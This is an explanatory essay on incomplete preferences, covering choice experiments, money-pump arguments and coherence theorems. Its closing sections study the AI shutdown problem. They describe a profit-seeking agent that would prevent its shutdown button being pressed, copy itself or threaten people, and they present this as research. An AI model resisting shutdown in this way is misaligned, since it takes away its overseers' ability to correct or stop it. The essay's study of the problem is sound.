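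Two results support his proposal. Suzumura proved that preferences satisfy the condition exactly when one can extend them to a complete and transitive order without overturning any strict preference. For complete preferences, the condition is equivalent to transitivity, because any violation of transitivity then creates a forbidden cycle.

The teacher's example does little to support it, though. If a fourth student, Dan, scores 56–65 in maths and 76–85 in English, he matches Bob in maths and beats him in English, so the teacher ranks Dan above Bob. But Carol beats Dan in maths and Dan beats Carol in English, so the teacher ranks them equal. This gives Dan ≻ Bob ~ Carol ~ Dan, which violates Suzumura consistency. If Bob, Carol and Dan are the only candidates, strong maximality removes Bob, then Carol because she is tied with Bob, then Dan because he is tied with Carol, leaving nobody. The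 problem arises because the teacher treats two students as tied when each is better at one subject, which looks more like incomparability. If she left Bob and Carol unranked relative to each other, her ranking of the original three students would be transitive.

A critic of completeness can use the small-improvement argument, in which a raise doesn't make Leah prefer law to music, without assuming transitivity in general. Bradley's condition, Suzumura consistency, is enough. Under this condition, Leah could be indifferent between law and music and have a gap between law with the raise and music, so the argument no longer shows where her gap is. It still shows that she has one, because complete preferences that satisfy the condition are transitive, and no complete and transitive order fits her pattern.

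### What maximality looks like from outside

Suppose Maria follows maximality. She may choose either option from {A, B}, where A is the mountains and B is the beach. If the travel agent adds A+, the mountains with a games room, she may choose A+ or B but no longer A. This violates property β, because she accepts both A and B from the smaller menu but, of those two, only B from the larger one. Property α holds, because removing options from a menu can't add anything that she prefers to an option she already accepts.

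An observer usually sees one pick from each menu, not everything that Maria would have accepted. Her picks might then look like this:

| Menu | What she may choose | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| A+, A | A+ | A+ |
| A, B | Either | A |
| B, A+ | Either | B |

If the observer reads each pick as a strict preference, he will conclude that Maria prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+, which is a cycle. But her only strict preference is for A+ over A. If she tosses a fair coin whenever she has a gap between two options, this cycle will appear a quarter of the time.

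Michael Mandler modelled agents of this kind in 2005. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) summarizes his approach as using two relations: an agent's choices, which are complete by construction but may be intransitive, and her tastes, which may be incomplete but are transitive wherever she can compare.

Someone who is indifferent between three options can also choose in a cycle. But indifference can't explain Maria's choices if the observer knows that she strictly prefers A+ to A. If her preferences were complete and transitive, picking A over B and B over A+ would imply A ≽ A+, which contradicts that strict preference.

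### Recovering indifference and indecision

Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed that a full choice function can be enough to tell gaps from indifference. In Bradley's version of the test, an agent is indifferent between two options if, from every menu that contains both, she accepts both or neither. Maria accepts both A and B when they are the only options, but when A+ is added she rejects A and still accepts B, so she has a gap between A and B. If two travel agents offered A at the same price, she would reject both offers once A+ was added, and the test would correctly find her indifferent between them. In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2022) give a definition equivalent to Eliaz and Ok's in terms of preferences, on which the agent strictly prefers something to one of the two options only if she also strictly prefers it to the other.

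The Weak Axiom excludes Maria's choices, so Eliaz and Ok's *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006) relaxes it. Under the Weak Axiom, an agent must accept an option on a menu if she ever accepts it when one of the options she chooses from that menu is available. Under the weaker axiom, she must accept it only if, for every option she chooses from that menu, she sometimes accepts it when that chosen option is available. Maria may therefore reject A from {A, A+, B}, because she never accepts A when A+ is available. Lombardi's *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?* (2007) shows that, under the weaker axiom, nothing on the menu dominates a chosen option, and each rejected option is dominated by at least one chosen option.

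For this method to work, the observer must know every option the agent would accept, from menus of three or more as well as from pairs, and the agent's preferences must stay the same throughout. There must also be a third option that ranks above one of the pair but not the other. If the only holidays were the plain mountains, the plain beach and the lake, Maria would accept everything on every menu, and the test would wrongly show that she is indifferent between all three. The test makes the opposite error for Rubinstein's man who can't tell close numbers apart. Like the sweetening test, it would indicate a gap in his preferences where he is indifferent.

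In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 participants 50 menus drawn from six pairs of gift cards and let them select as many pairs as they liked. One menu, drawn at random, determined the reward. Participants who then wanted something they hadn't selected from that menu received less cash, which discouraged careless answers. For 100 participants, removing at most 15 of the 50 decisions made the rest consistent with utility maximization, and 83% of that group had at least one indifference. The analysis assumes complete preferences, so it can't detect incomplete ones. In another version of the study, Gerasimou let some participants avoid or delay a choice at a small expected cost. Utility maximization best explained the choices of 33% of the participants and incomplete preferences those of 22%, while none of the models tested explained the remaining 45% well.

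### Ignoring a small bonus

Most experimenters look for a simpler sign of a gap in preferences. One option is the sweetening test, in which an indifferent person should switch for any bonus, but a person with a gap may not.

People with complete preferences don't always switch so sharply, because they may overlook a small bonus or make mistakes. If Leah's choices are noisy and she picks law half the time, an extra $1,000 might raise that to 55%, and nobody could tell this from a gap in her preferences by observing a single choice. Repeating the choice with larger and larger bonuses would help. The share of choices for law should rise steadily if her choices are noisy, whereas with a gap it could stay flat until the bonus is large enough for her to prefer law. However, the share would also rise steadily with a gap if the bonus affected how she picks within it.

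An experimenter can also measure how wide a gap in a person's preferences is. Karni and Vierø describe a measure that Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed in 2006: the width of the range of sure amounts that the person can't rank against a gamble, divided by the difference between the gamble's two prizes. If she can't rank any amount from $40 to $50 against an even chance of $100 or nothing, her score is 0.1. Indifference would normally hold at only one amount, which gives a score of zero.

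### Paying to defer

Someone who can't rank two options might pay to put off choosing. Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this with headsets in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022). Some participants had to choose a headset from every menu, while others could defer the choice to the end of the experiment for a small cost. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% of those who could defer did so, and choices were more coherent in that group than in the group that had to choose.

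Some participants chose consistently but departed from utility maximization by deferring. The behavior of most of them fits a model close to optimality, in which an agent chooses an option if it is preferred to all the others and defers if there is no such option.

People with complete preferences also have reasons to wait. They may expect to learn more about the headsets, want to avoid the effort of deciding now, or dislike everything on the menu. The greater coherence doesn't prove that preferences are incomplete either. If people skip the decisions they find hardest, and would make the most mistakes in them, their remaining decisions will look more consistent whether or not their preferences are complete.

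### Choosing to randomize

A person who can't rank two options might be happy to let a coin decide. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva let people randomize in each row of a price list, where the amount on offer changes from row to row. Between 50% and 75% of them randomized in a way consistent with having a range of amounts they couldn't rank against the other option.

But some people like to randomize, and can have good reason to. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you win if you correctly name the colour of the next ball drawn. If you let a fair coin pick the colour, your chance of winning is 50% whatever the proportions are. Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities may therefore strictly prefer flipping the coin to naming either colour, even if her preferences are complete.

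Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to separate the two motives. As Karni and Vierø describe the design, participants chose between a bet with an unknown chance of winning and a series of lotteries with the same prizes and known chances. They could also choose an even mixture of the bet and the lottery. Indifference can explain choosing the mixture once, but not several times, because anyone indifferent between the bet and a 40% lottery should prefer a 45% lottery to the bet. Cettolin and Riedl then asked participants to pay to keep the mixture. Someone who strictly prefers mixing should be willing to pay a low enough price. About half of the participants chose the mixture several times but sometimes refused to pay.

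Cettolin and Riedl also argue that mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference don't explain this pattern. Even so, the pattern conflicts with complete preferences only if the participants also satisfy Certainty Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same known lottery doesn't change which one the agent prefers. A defender of completeness could reject that axiom, or say that the participants liked mixing, but not enough to pay for it. *Difficult Decisions* describes an experiment that tests much more general classes of complete preferences. Choices that didn't fit expected utility usually didn't fit those classes either, and the participants who made such choices also tended to randomize deliberately.

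### Staying with the status quo

Truman Bewley's model of incomplete preferences adds an assumption of inertia, under which an agent gives up what she has only for something she strictly prefers. If Maria holds a beach voucher, she won't swap it for a mountain voucher, even one that includes a games room, and if she holds a plain mountain voucher, she won't swap it for the beach. Maximality would allow all these swaps, so inertia doesn't follow from her incomplete preferences alone.

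In a market, inertia produces a range of prices at which the agent does nothing. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the summer is cool, Maria cares only about expected money, and she puts the chance of a cool summer between 30% and 70%. She buys the ticket if it costs less than $3, and once she owns it she sells only for more than $7. Someone who is sure the chance is 50% buys below $5 and sells above it. Karni and Vierø show in a simple portfolio model that the more incomplete an investor's preferences are, the less she responds to price changes and the harder her holdings are to predict.

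Maria's refusal to buy the ticket at $4 doesn't show that her preferences are incomplete. She might judge every option by its worst case across a range of probabilities, which would make her preferences complete. The ticket's worst-case value is $3, so she wouldn't pay $4. If she already owned the ticket, she would sell it for $4 under this rule but keep it under Bewley's inertia.

Experimental data are often roughly consistent with such complete preferences. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, 154 participants divided money among three assets, two of which had unknown chances of paying off. Only 28.6% scored above 0.9 on an efficiency index for expected utility with a single, uniform prior, compared with 68.2% for a wider class of complete preferences that allows several priors. A high score doesn't rule out incomplete preferences, though, because participants had to choose something from every budget.

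Loss aversion can explain why Maria keeps a ticket that she wouldn't have bought. If losing the ticket feels worse than gaining it feels good, she may demand more for it than she would pay. Lim (2019) notes that such reference points lead people to violate the Weak Axiom. People also keep what they have out of habit or to avoid the trouble of switching. To tell these causes from a gap in her preferences, we can offer Maria the ticket or a sum of money when she holds neither. If loss aversion was the only cause, there should be a sum at which she is indifferent, and adding any small bonus to either option should then make her choose it.

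### Asking people what they can't rank

Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 online participants to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or answer "I don't know". The researchers used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences, and paid some participants according to the gamble that the estimate favoured in a choice they never saw. "I don't know" answers didn't enter the estimate, so participants had a reason to use that answer when they weren't sure.

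Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but only about 3% of all comparisons got that answer. Participants seemed to understand the difference between a gap in their preferences and a tie. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to call gambles tied when the payoffs were close together, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were far apart.

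These participants' preference gaps seem to come mostly from their tastes, rather than from imprecise beliefs as in Bewley's model. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told about 300 new participants the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap.

Other experiments that allowed similar answers found very different rates, perhaps because the answers had different consequences. In studies by Michèle Cohen and colleagues in the 1980s, "I don't know" meant that the experimenter chose for the participant, and about 10% of people were undecided. In a 2015 study by Robin Cubitt and colleagues, 87% of participants said they were unsure at least once. They still had to state where they would switch from one option to the other, so admitting doubt carried no penalty.

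The type of decision probably matters too. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs or replaced them with long sums, 76% of a new group said at least once that they didn't know, although many may only have lacked information. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a harder kind of case, in which someone must choose which of two patients gets a kidney. One would live 10 more years and has one dependent, and the other would live 20 more years and has none. People may still feel torn even though they have all the facts.

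Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also went through the same 50 pairs with no option but to choose one of the two gambles. In 14% of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. If each reversal reveals a gap in the person's preferences that they weren't aware of, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. Pairs with more reversals also tended to be those for which more people said they didn't know (a correlation of about 0.8), which supports this reading.

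But people with complete preferences could also have doubts and make mistakes when a pair is hard to judge. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines 323 earlier experiments in which people's choices seemed to conflict with the values they put on the options. Stable preferences plus noise could account for 80–90% of those experiments, although the fit was often poor once the analysis included each person's stated valuation. The 98% figure therefore depends on treating every reversal as a gap, while the 39% figure counts only people who said they had one.

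## Money-pump arguments for completeness

Under maximality, Maria may swap one holiday for another whenever she has a preferential gap between them, and doing so can cost her money. Suppose she holds a voucher for the mountains (A) and knows that a travel agent will make her two offers. He will first offer to swap it for a voucher for the beach (B). If she accepts, he will offer to return the mountain voucher in exchange for the beach voucher and $10, which would leave her with the mountains and $10 less (A−). She strictly prefers A to A−, but $10 is too little to give her a preference between the mountains and the beach, so she has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B.

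She may therefore make both swaps, and if she does, she has paid $10 for the voucher she started with. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and traces it to Ruth Chang.

The pump permits a loss but doesn't force one. After the first swap, Maria may keep the beach voucher, and then she hasn't lost anything, since she didn't prefer the mountains to the beach. A forcing pump, in which rationality required her to go along with the scheme at every step, would be much better evidence that the gap in her preferences is irrational.

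### Why a cautious agent refuses the first swap

Maria knows about both offers in advance, so she can avoid the loss by refusing the first swap. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires her to refuse it:

1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. So making both swaps is irrational.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
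3. The second swap isn't irrational. By then the free mountain voucher is gone, and Maria has no preference between the two options that remain.
4. So if she makes both swaps, the first one is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what she will in fact choose later. So the first swap is irrational even if she would go on to keep the beach voucher.

Step 3 relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at a point depends only on what is still available there. Step 5 relies on a principle Gustafsson calls future-choice independence, under which Maria's predictions about her later choices can affect what is rational now, but the later choices themselves cannot.

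The argument supports a more general rule, which Gustafsson calls precautionary backward induction. Backward induction means predicting your later choices and using those predictions to choose now. The precautionary version covers cases where more than one later choice would be reasonable. It forbids choosing X over Y if X could lead to something worse than a possible result of Y, while no possible result of Y is worse than a possible result of X. A result counts as possible only if the agent could reach it without making an irrational choice. Maria should therefore keep A, because swapping the mountains for the beach could leave her with A−, which is worse than A, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to A.

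This rule protects her from the simple pump, but not from one in which every path carries a similar risk. Suppose she must first pick which of two choices to face later, one between B and A− or one between A and B− (the beach with $10 less). On either path she might pay for a holiday that she could have had for free on the other. But she might also not pay, so this pump isn't forcing.

### The Precaution Money Pump

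Gustafsson's forcing pump exploits Maria's caution. She again starts with the mountain voucher, and the travel agent tells her that he will make up to four offers. We assume that her preferential gap between the two holidays remains even with fees of $10 or $20.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the mountain voucher, pays $10, and he leaves (A−) | Offer 2 |
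| 2 | She keeps the mountain voucher, pays $20, and he leaves (A−−) | Offer 3 |
| 3 | She swaps it for the beach voucher (B) | Offer 4 |
| 4 | She swaps it for the beach voucher and pays $10 (B−) | She keeps the mountain voucher for free (A) |

Maria reasons backwards from the last offer.

- *Offer 4*: she has a gap between A and B−, so neither choice is irrational.
- *Offer 3*: she can take B, or go on and end up with A or B−. B− is worse than B, and she doesn't prefer A to B. Caution therefore requires her to take B.
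- *Offer 2*: since she would take B at offer 3, she is in effect choosing between A−− and B. She has a gap between them, so neither choice is irrational.
- *Offer 1*: she can take A−, or go on and end up with A−− or B. A−− is worse than A−, and she doesn't prefer B to A−. Caution therefore requires her to take A−.

So she pays $10 for a voucher that she could have kept for free by refusing four times.

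Maria could reach offer 4 only by irrationally refusing offer 3, so it may seem odd to assume that she would choose rationally at offer 4. Gustafsson avoids this assumption. He supposes only that she is rational, and trusts herself to be, at offers she can reach without an irrational choice. If she could reach offer 4 without one, the reasoning above would make it irrational to refuse offer 3, which is a contradiction. If she could reach offer 3 but not offer 4, she would take B at offer 3, and caution would make it irrational to refuse offer 1, which is again a contradiction. If she could reach offer 2 but not offer 3, refusing offer 2 would be irrational, so she would pay $20 there and should instead pay $10 at offer 1. In every case, she accepts offer 1.

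The argument needs several principles besides decision-tree separability and future-choice independence:

- *Unexploitability*: it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. Gustafsson also needs a version of this that covers the choice between offers 3 and 4, where the free option isn't the one Maria started with.
- *Rational decomposition*: an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, as in step 2 above.
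- *Insensitivity to small losses*: some small loss leaves a gap open. If any loss would close it, the gap would make no practical difference, and Gustafsson treats it as indifference. He also assumes symmetry, so that if a small deduction from the mountains leaves the gap open, some deduction from the beach does too.
- *Preferential invulnerability*: if an agent's preferences would force it to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational even if that situation never arises.

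One can drop future-choice independence and rational decomposition by assuming precautionary backward induction directly, since they serve only to derive Maria's caution.

As Gustafsson understands completeness, Maria only needs a way to rank any two options if she compares them. She doesn't need to have ranked every pair already, just as a calculator doesn't need to store every sum to add numbers.

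### Whether caution is required

At offer 3, Maria takes the beach because she might otherwise accept offer 4. But she will decide about offer 4 herself. If she is sure she would refuse it, refusing offer 3 amounts to choosing the mountains over the beach, which is consistent with her preferences.

Even if Maria isn't sure whether she would accept offer 4, she may have no reason to prefer the beach. Suppose each $10 she loses lowers each child's utility by 0.1. The mountains are worth 4 to Eva and 1 to Leo, the beach is worth 1 to Eva and 4 to Leo, and B− is worth 0.9 to Eva and 3.9 to Leo. If Maria thinks she would accept offer 4 with probability q, then refusing offer 3 is worth 4 − 3.1q to Eva, which is more than the beach's 1 if q is below about 97%. So on the expected multi-utility model, Maria has a gap between accepting and refusing offer 3 at any such probability, and a small risk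 of choosing badly doesn't make the beach preferable.

Gustafsson replies that his derivation of caution doesn't mention probabilities, so it applies even if Maria is certain what she would choose. Wlodek Rabinowicz has challenged step 2 of the derivation with a case like Maria's. The first swap in the simple pump is good for Leo and the second is good for Eva, but together they leave both children worse off. On his view, the sequence is irrational although neither swap is. When Gustafsson objected that the example relies on short-sighted choice, Rabinowicz suggested adding that the agent is wrongly confident that she will keep the beach voucher. Gustafsson answers that a ban on the sequence couldn't guide her unless it made some single choice irrational.

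His answer is a good reason to want a requirement that applies at the moment of choice, but it doesn't show that the first swap is the mistake. If Maria had good grounds for her confidence, her error seems to be that she didn't do what she expected to do.

### Never choosing below a refused option

The philosopher Elliott Thornley offers a simpler way to avoid money pumps. An agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option if it strictly prefers one it earlier turned down. In the simple pump, if Maria has traded A for B, she won't take A−, so she keeps the beach voucher.

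The policy also defeats the Precaution Money Pump. At offer 4, Maria has already turned down B, so she won't take B− and keeps A. At offer 2, she has already turned down A−, so she won't take A−−. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to A or B. She prefers A to A− and doesn't prefer A− to B, so the cautious rule now requires her to refuse offer 1.

Thornley argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows all the offers in advance, and that it can use backward induction. For example, an agent might be able to take X now or go on to choose between Y and Z.

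1. The agent goes on only if it doesn't strictly prefer X to both Y and Z. Otherwise it would foresee a worse result and take X.
2. Suppose the policy then makes it act against its preferences. This could happen only if the policy rules out one option, say Y, because X ≻ Y, and the agent has to take Z although Y ≻ Z.
3. By transitivity, X ≻ Z. So the agent strictly prefers X to both Y and Z, which contradicts step 1.

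Transitivity is essential because Thornley's policy protects agents with gaps without making them act against their preferences, but it can't do this for agents with cycles. Imagine someone who prefers the mountains to the beach, the beach to the lake, and the lake to the mountains. He holds a mountain voucher and can pay a small fee to be left alone. If he declines, he can swap the voucher for the beach, and if he declines that too, he can swap it for the lake. He would take the lake at the last offer, so he would take the beach at the second, since he prefers it to the lake. He therefore pays the fee at the first offer, because he prefers the mountains, even with the fee, to the beach. Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump. Thornley's policy would forbid taking the lake after turning down the beach, but then the man would have to keep the mountain voucher although he prefers the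 lake.

The policy also needs restating when chance is involved. Suppose Maria turns down the mountains for an even chance of a much better holiday, and loses. Her remaining options are to stay at home, with or without paying $10. Both are worse than the mountains, so the policy as worded forbids both, although her gamble may have been reasonable. A workable rule has to compare plans, including what to do after each possible event, rather than just final results.

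### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives such a rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent keeps the still-available plans that strong maximality permits. From these, it may follow any plan that wasn't strictly dominated earlier by another such plan. In the simple pump, Maria starts with three plans, which end in A, B and A−. Since she strictly prefers A to A−, the plan that ends in A dominates the one that ends in A−. After the first swap, strong maximality would permit both A− and B, but the earlier comparison rules out A−.

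Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it to take a sure loss, and if it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely permit it to. His theorems apply to agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences, which needn't be complete or transitive.

- An agent that looks only at the choice in front of it and uses ordinary strong maximality can't be forced into a loss when nothing is uncertain.
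- An agent that makes a fresh plan at each point, using Dynamic Strong Maximality, ends up only with results that were permissible at the start, and may end up with any of them. Its earlier and later judgments about plans also agree under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- An agent that uses backward induction with Dynamic Strong Maximality doesn't need that condition about probabilities. Ordinary strong maximality isn't enough for this agent.

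The Precaution Money Pump isn't a counterexample to the first result. If Maria were short-sighted, she would refuse offer 1 because she prefers A to A−. She pays because of her caution about later choices, not her preferences alone.

The proofs assume that decision trees are finite and that preferences don't change as the agent moves through the tree. Petersen also assumes precise probabilities, although incomplete preferences can come from imprecise ones. An agent that doesn't know about some later options may miss a better result, but this can also happen to an agent with complete preferences.

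A more serious worry is that the rule avoids losses by making preferences complete in practice. In the simple pump, Maria ends up with A or B and never with A−, just as someone indifferent between A and B would. But if A has never been available, Maria may choose A− over B, which the indifferent person wouldn't do. Her choices across different situations still can't fit any complete and transitive order.

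Petersen calls the gradual loss of this freedom "trammelling". He argues that none occurs if the agent knows the whole decision tree, because each plan that was permissible at the start remains one that the agent could have chosen. If the agent later discovers new options, it may have to treat some unranked options as ranked. But trammelling is limited when preference and comparability are both transitive and there are no chance events. The possible results then fall into classes, where the agent can rank results within a class but not across classes, and its choice remains arbitrary between at least as many results as there are classes.

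Critics answer that an agent's actual choices matter more than those it could have made. Once the agent has settled on a plan, it acts as if it had a complete ranking with that plan at the top. This is right about behaviour within a single decision tree, which may be what we care about for some purposes. But the ranking needn't carry over to another agent of the same design, which may pick a different permissible plan.

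### Past options as sunk costs

Gustafsson argues in reply to Thornley that the policy is a form of resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to a plan because it adopted that plan earlier. In his view, Maria has no reason to rule out A− after the first swap, because her earlier chance to have A is a sunk cost and A− isn't worse than anything still available. He also points out that agents can avoid these pumps by having complete preferences, so the wish to avoid them can't by itself justify the policy.

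The same objection applies to offer 4. When Maria planned to keep the mountains, the reason not to plan for B− was that B was available and better. Once she has refused B, that reason no longer applies.

The blog post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent could look at the whole tree, pick a result in which it hasn't lost money, and stick to the path that leads there. Gustafsson says memory isn't the issue. Maria can remember that she once held the mountain voucher, but he sees no reason for the memory to affect her choice.

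*On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability for another reason, appealing to updateless agents, which choose the overall policy that is best as judged at the start and then carry it out. This may require them to act against their later preferences, which Gustafsson considers irrational. Thornley's policy requires much less, because it applies only when the agent prefers neither option.

Other kinds of resolute agent face different problems. If Maria closes her preferential gap as soon as she adopts a plan, she escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences she was supposed to defend. She could instead care about being pumped, so that she ranks "A− when I could have had A" below A−. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about being pumped for its own sake, since the lost opportunity no longer affects what she can get.

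An agent could follow Thornley's policy as a habit without ever making a choice that separability forbids. Separability implies that choosing A− after the first swap isn't irrational, but it doesn't imply that choosing B is irrational. Gustafsson accepts that following a plan whenever you don't prefer to deviate is compatible with separability, but he objects to making this a requirement of rationality.

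The remaining dispute is whether the agent may rely on that habit. Gustafsson's kind of caution requires the agent to consider every later choice that wouldn't be irrational, including choices it is certain it won't make. If we accept this requirement, the Precaution Money Pump is a serious argument that rational preferences are complete. But the pump fails if an agent may plan around what it will actually do, even if past options are sunk costs.

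### Theorems cited for expected utility

In discussions of AI safety, people often use these ideas to predict how capable systems will behave. They claim that an agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They expect capable systems to avoid dominated strategies, and conclude that these systems will maximize expected utility. Some writers also infer that such systems will seek resources and resist being switched off.

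Writers often say that "coherence theorems" establish the first claim. They cite several results, which assume and show different things.

| Result | What it assumes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Complete, transitive, independent and continuous preferences over lotteries | The agent maximizes expected utility |
| Savage | Similar axioms, including completeness, but no given probabilities | The agent maximizes expected utility, with probabilities derived from its preferences |
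| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief | Beliefs that violate the laws of probability, or a faulty rule for updating them, expose it to a sure loss |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences over results in each possible circumstance | Roughly, a strategy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities |

Thornley argues that none of these results establishes the claim. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences.

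The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness by starting with a single number for the value of each result. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 6 to you in rain and 4 in sunshine, leaving it is worth 1 and 9, and taking a hat is worth 3 and 5. A coin flip between taking and leaving the umbrella averages 3.5 in rain and 6.5 in sunshine, so it beats the hat in both. The hat also isn't the best choice at any probability of rain. If you have a preferential gap between staying dry and having your hands free, you have no such numbers, and the theorem doesn't apply.

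Money-pump arguments address completeness, but their conclusions depend on premises like separability and caution, which people can reasonably reject. Thornley therefore doesn't count these arguments as theorems.

### The critics' answer

Thornley's critics reply that every theorem has assumptions, and that a plain English summary can't list them all. It is easy to prove a result that links avoiding losses to consistent preferences. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for switching between any two drinks, and nobody can lead it through a series of switches that ends where it began and leaves it with less money. If it would pay $1 to switch from water to coffee and $1 to switch from coffee to tea, it must demand at least $2 to switch from tea back to water, or more than $2 to make a gain overall. So it can't also be willing to pay for that last switch.

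This is a genuine theorem, but it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch, and it rules out only preference cycles. Critics and Thornley agree on these facts. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether earlier writers overlooked the assumption or just left it unstated. According to critics, others had also already pointed out that such theorems can't show that a system has preferences at all.

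The omission matters for predictions about AI either way. A capable system can avoid dominated strategies by having complete preferences, or by having incomplete ones and following a rule like Petersen's. Whether training would produce the first or the second is an empirical question that the theorems don't settle. In his 2023 paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales reached the compatible conclusion that avoiding exploitation doesn't imply maximizing expected utility.

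Even if rationality requires complete preferences, an AI system may not have them. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would lead to exploitation in even one possible situation, however unlikely. But an AI system that never meets a trader with the right four offers loses nothing by having gaps in its preferences, so competition needn't remove them. Gustafsson told Thornley that he didn't see why the principles behind separability should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. That may be so, but even a correct principle of rationality predicts a system's behaviour only if the system follows it.

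### What the pumps support without completeness

Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms of expected utility rely on completeness. This is true of the axioms in their usual strength, as Gustafsson had already argued for transitivity. But pumps for some weaker conditions don't assume completeness, such as the Upfront Money Pump against cycles of strict preference.

Gustafsson's pump for a weak form of independence doesn't either. Under this form, if Maria prefers X to Y, she mustn't prefer a lottery between Y and Z to the same lottery with X in place of Y. Suppose she has both preferences. She holds the lottery between Y and Z and can pay a small fee to keep it. If she refuses to pay and Y comes up, the trader will offer to swap it for X. She foresees that she would accept, which would leave her with the lottery between X and Z. She likes that lottery less, so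 she pays the fee, although she could have kept her original lottery for free by refusing both offers.

So if we grant Gustafsson's other premises, a system with gaps in its preferences still has to avoid cycles and reversals of this kind. But it doesn't have to rank every pair of options, so it needn't be an expected utility maximizer.

Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, raises a difficulty for this middle position. He argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps will violate transitivity if it obeys the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than another. He regards the money pump against intransitive preferences as more serious than the one against gaps. If he is right, defenders of Thornley's policy must reject that principle, because the proof that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences assumes transitivity.

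### Utility functions over whole histories

Even if capable systems have complete preferences and maximize expected utility, it doesn't follow that they will seek resources. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can cover a system's own actions and the whole history of what happens, as well as the final state of the world. For example, an AI trading system could rank every history in which it hides a transaction below every history in which it doesn't, however much profit it makes. The post claims that systems with preferences about their actions can in theory be arbitrarily competitive, but this doesn't show that developers know how to train them.

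If utility functions may cover whole histories, however, we can find one to fit any given behaviour, just as unlimited redescription of the options can make any choices consistent. The claim that capable systems maximize expected utility would then be uninformative. Bushnaq replies that the theory still constrains behaviour as a matter of degree, because the less coherently a system acts, the longer the utility function needed to describe it. On this view, expected utility is a good model of a system when a short utility function predicts what it does.

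By that standard, a system that chose like Maria might be better modelled with incomplete preferences. We could use the children's two utility functions and the rule against choosing anything worse than a refused option to predict which options she would reject. A single utility function would have to treat A− as acceptable alongside B if the mountains had never been on offer, but not if she had already turned them down for free. It would therefore have to depend on her earlier options, which makes it the longer description.

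## Incomplete preferences and agents that accept shutdown

Competition needn't remove the gaps in an AI system's preferences, and some researchers want to create them on purpose. Thornley thinks an agent with the right gaps would let people switch it off, even if it had learned goals that nobody intended.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that meets three requirements:

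1. It shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Nate Soares and colleagues posed a version of this problem in 2015. It doesn't arise for a game-playing system like DeepMind's MuZero, which has no information about being switched off and no way to prevent it. But an agent that can browse the web, run code and send messages might disable its shutdown button, copy itself to another server, or threaten anyone about to press the button.

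### Why an agent would interfere with the button

Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop and cares only about profit. It expects the shop to make $1,000 if the agent keeps running and $400 if the agent shuts down tonight. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to keep it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed.

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 50% | $700 |
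| Prevent | 10% | $940 |
| Cause | 90% | $460 |

An agent that maximizes expected profit will choose Prevent. Thornley's First Theorem reaches the same result without assuming that the agent has a utility function. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates it, the theorem has six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu.
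- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a result it likes better.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between results to which it is indifferent.
- It predicts its later choices and uses these predictions to choose now.
- It cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers to stop will reliably try to get it pressed.

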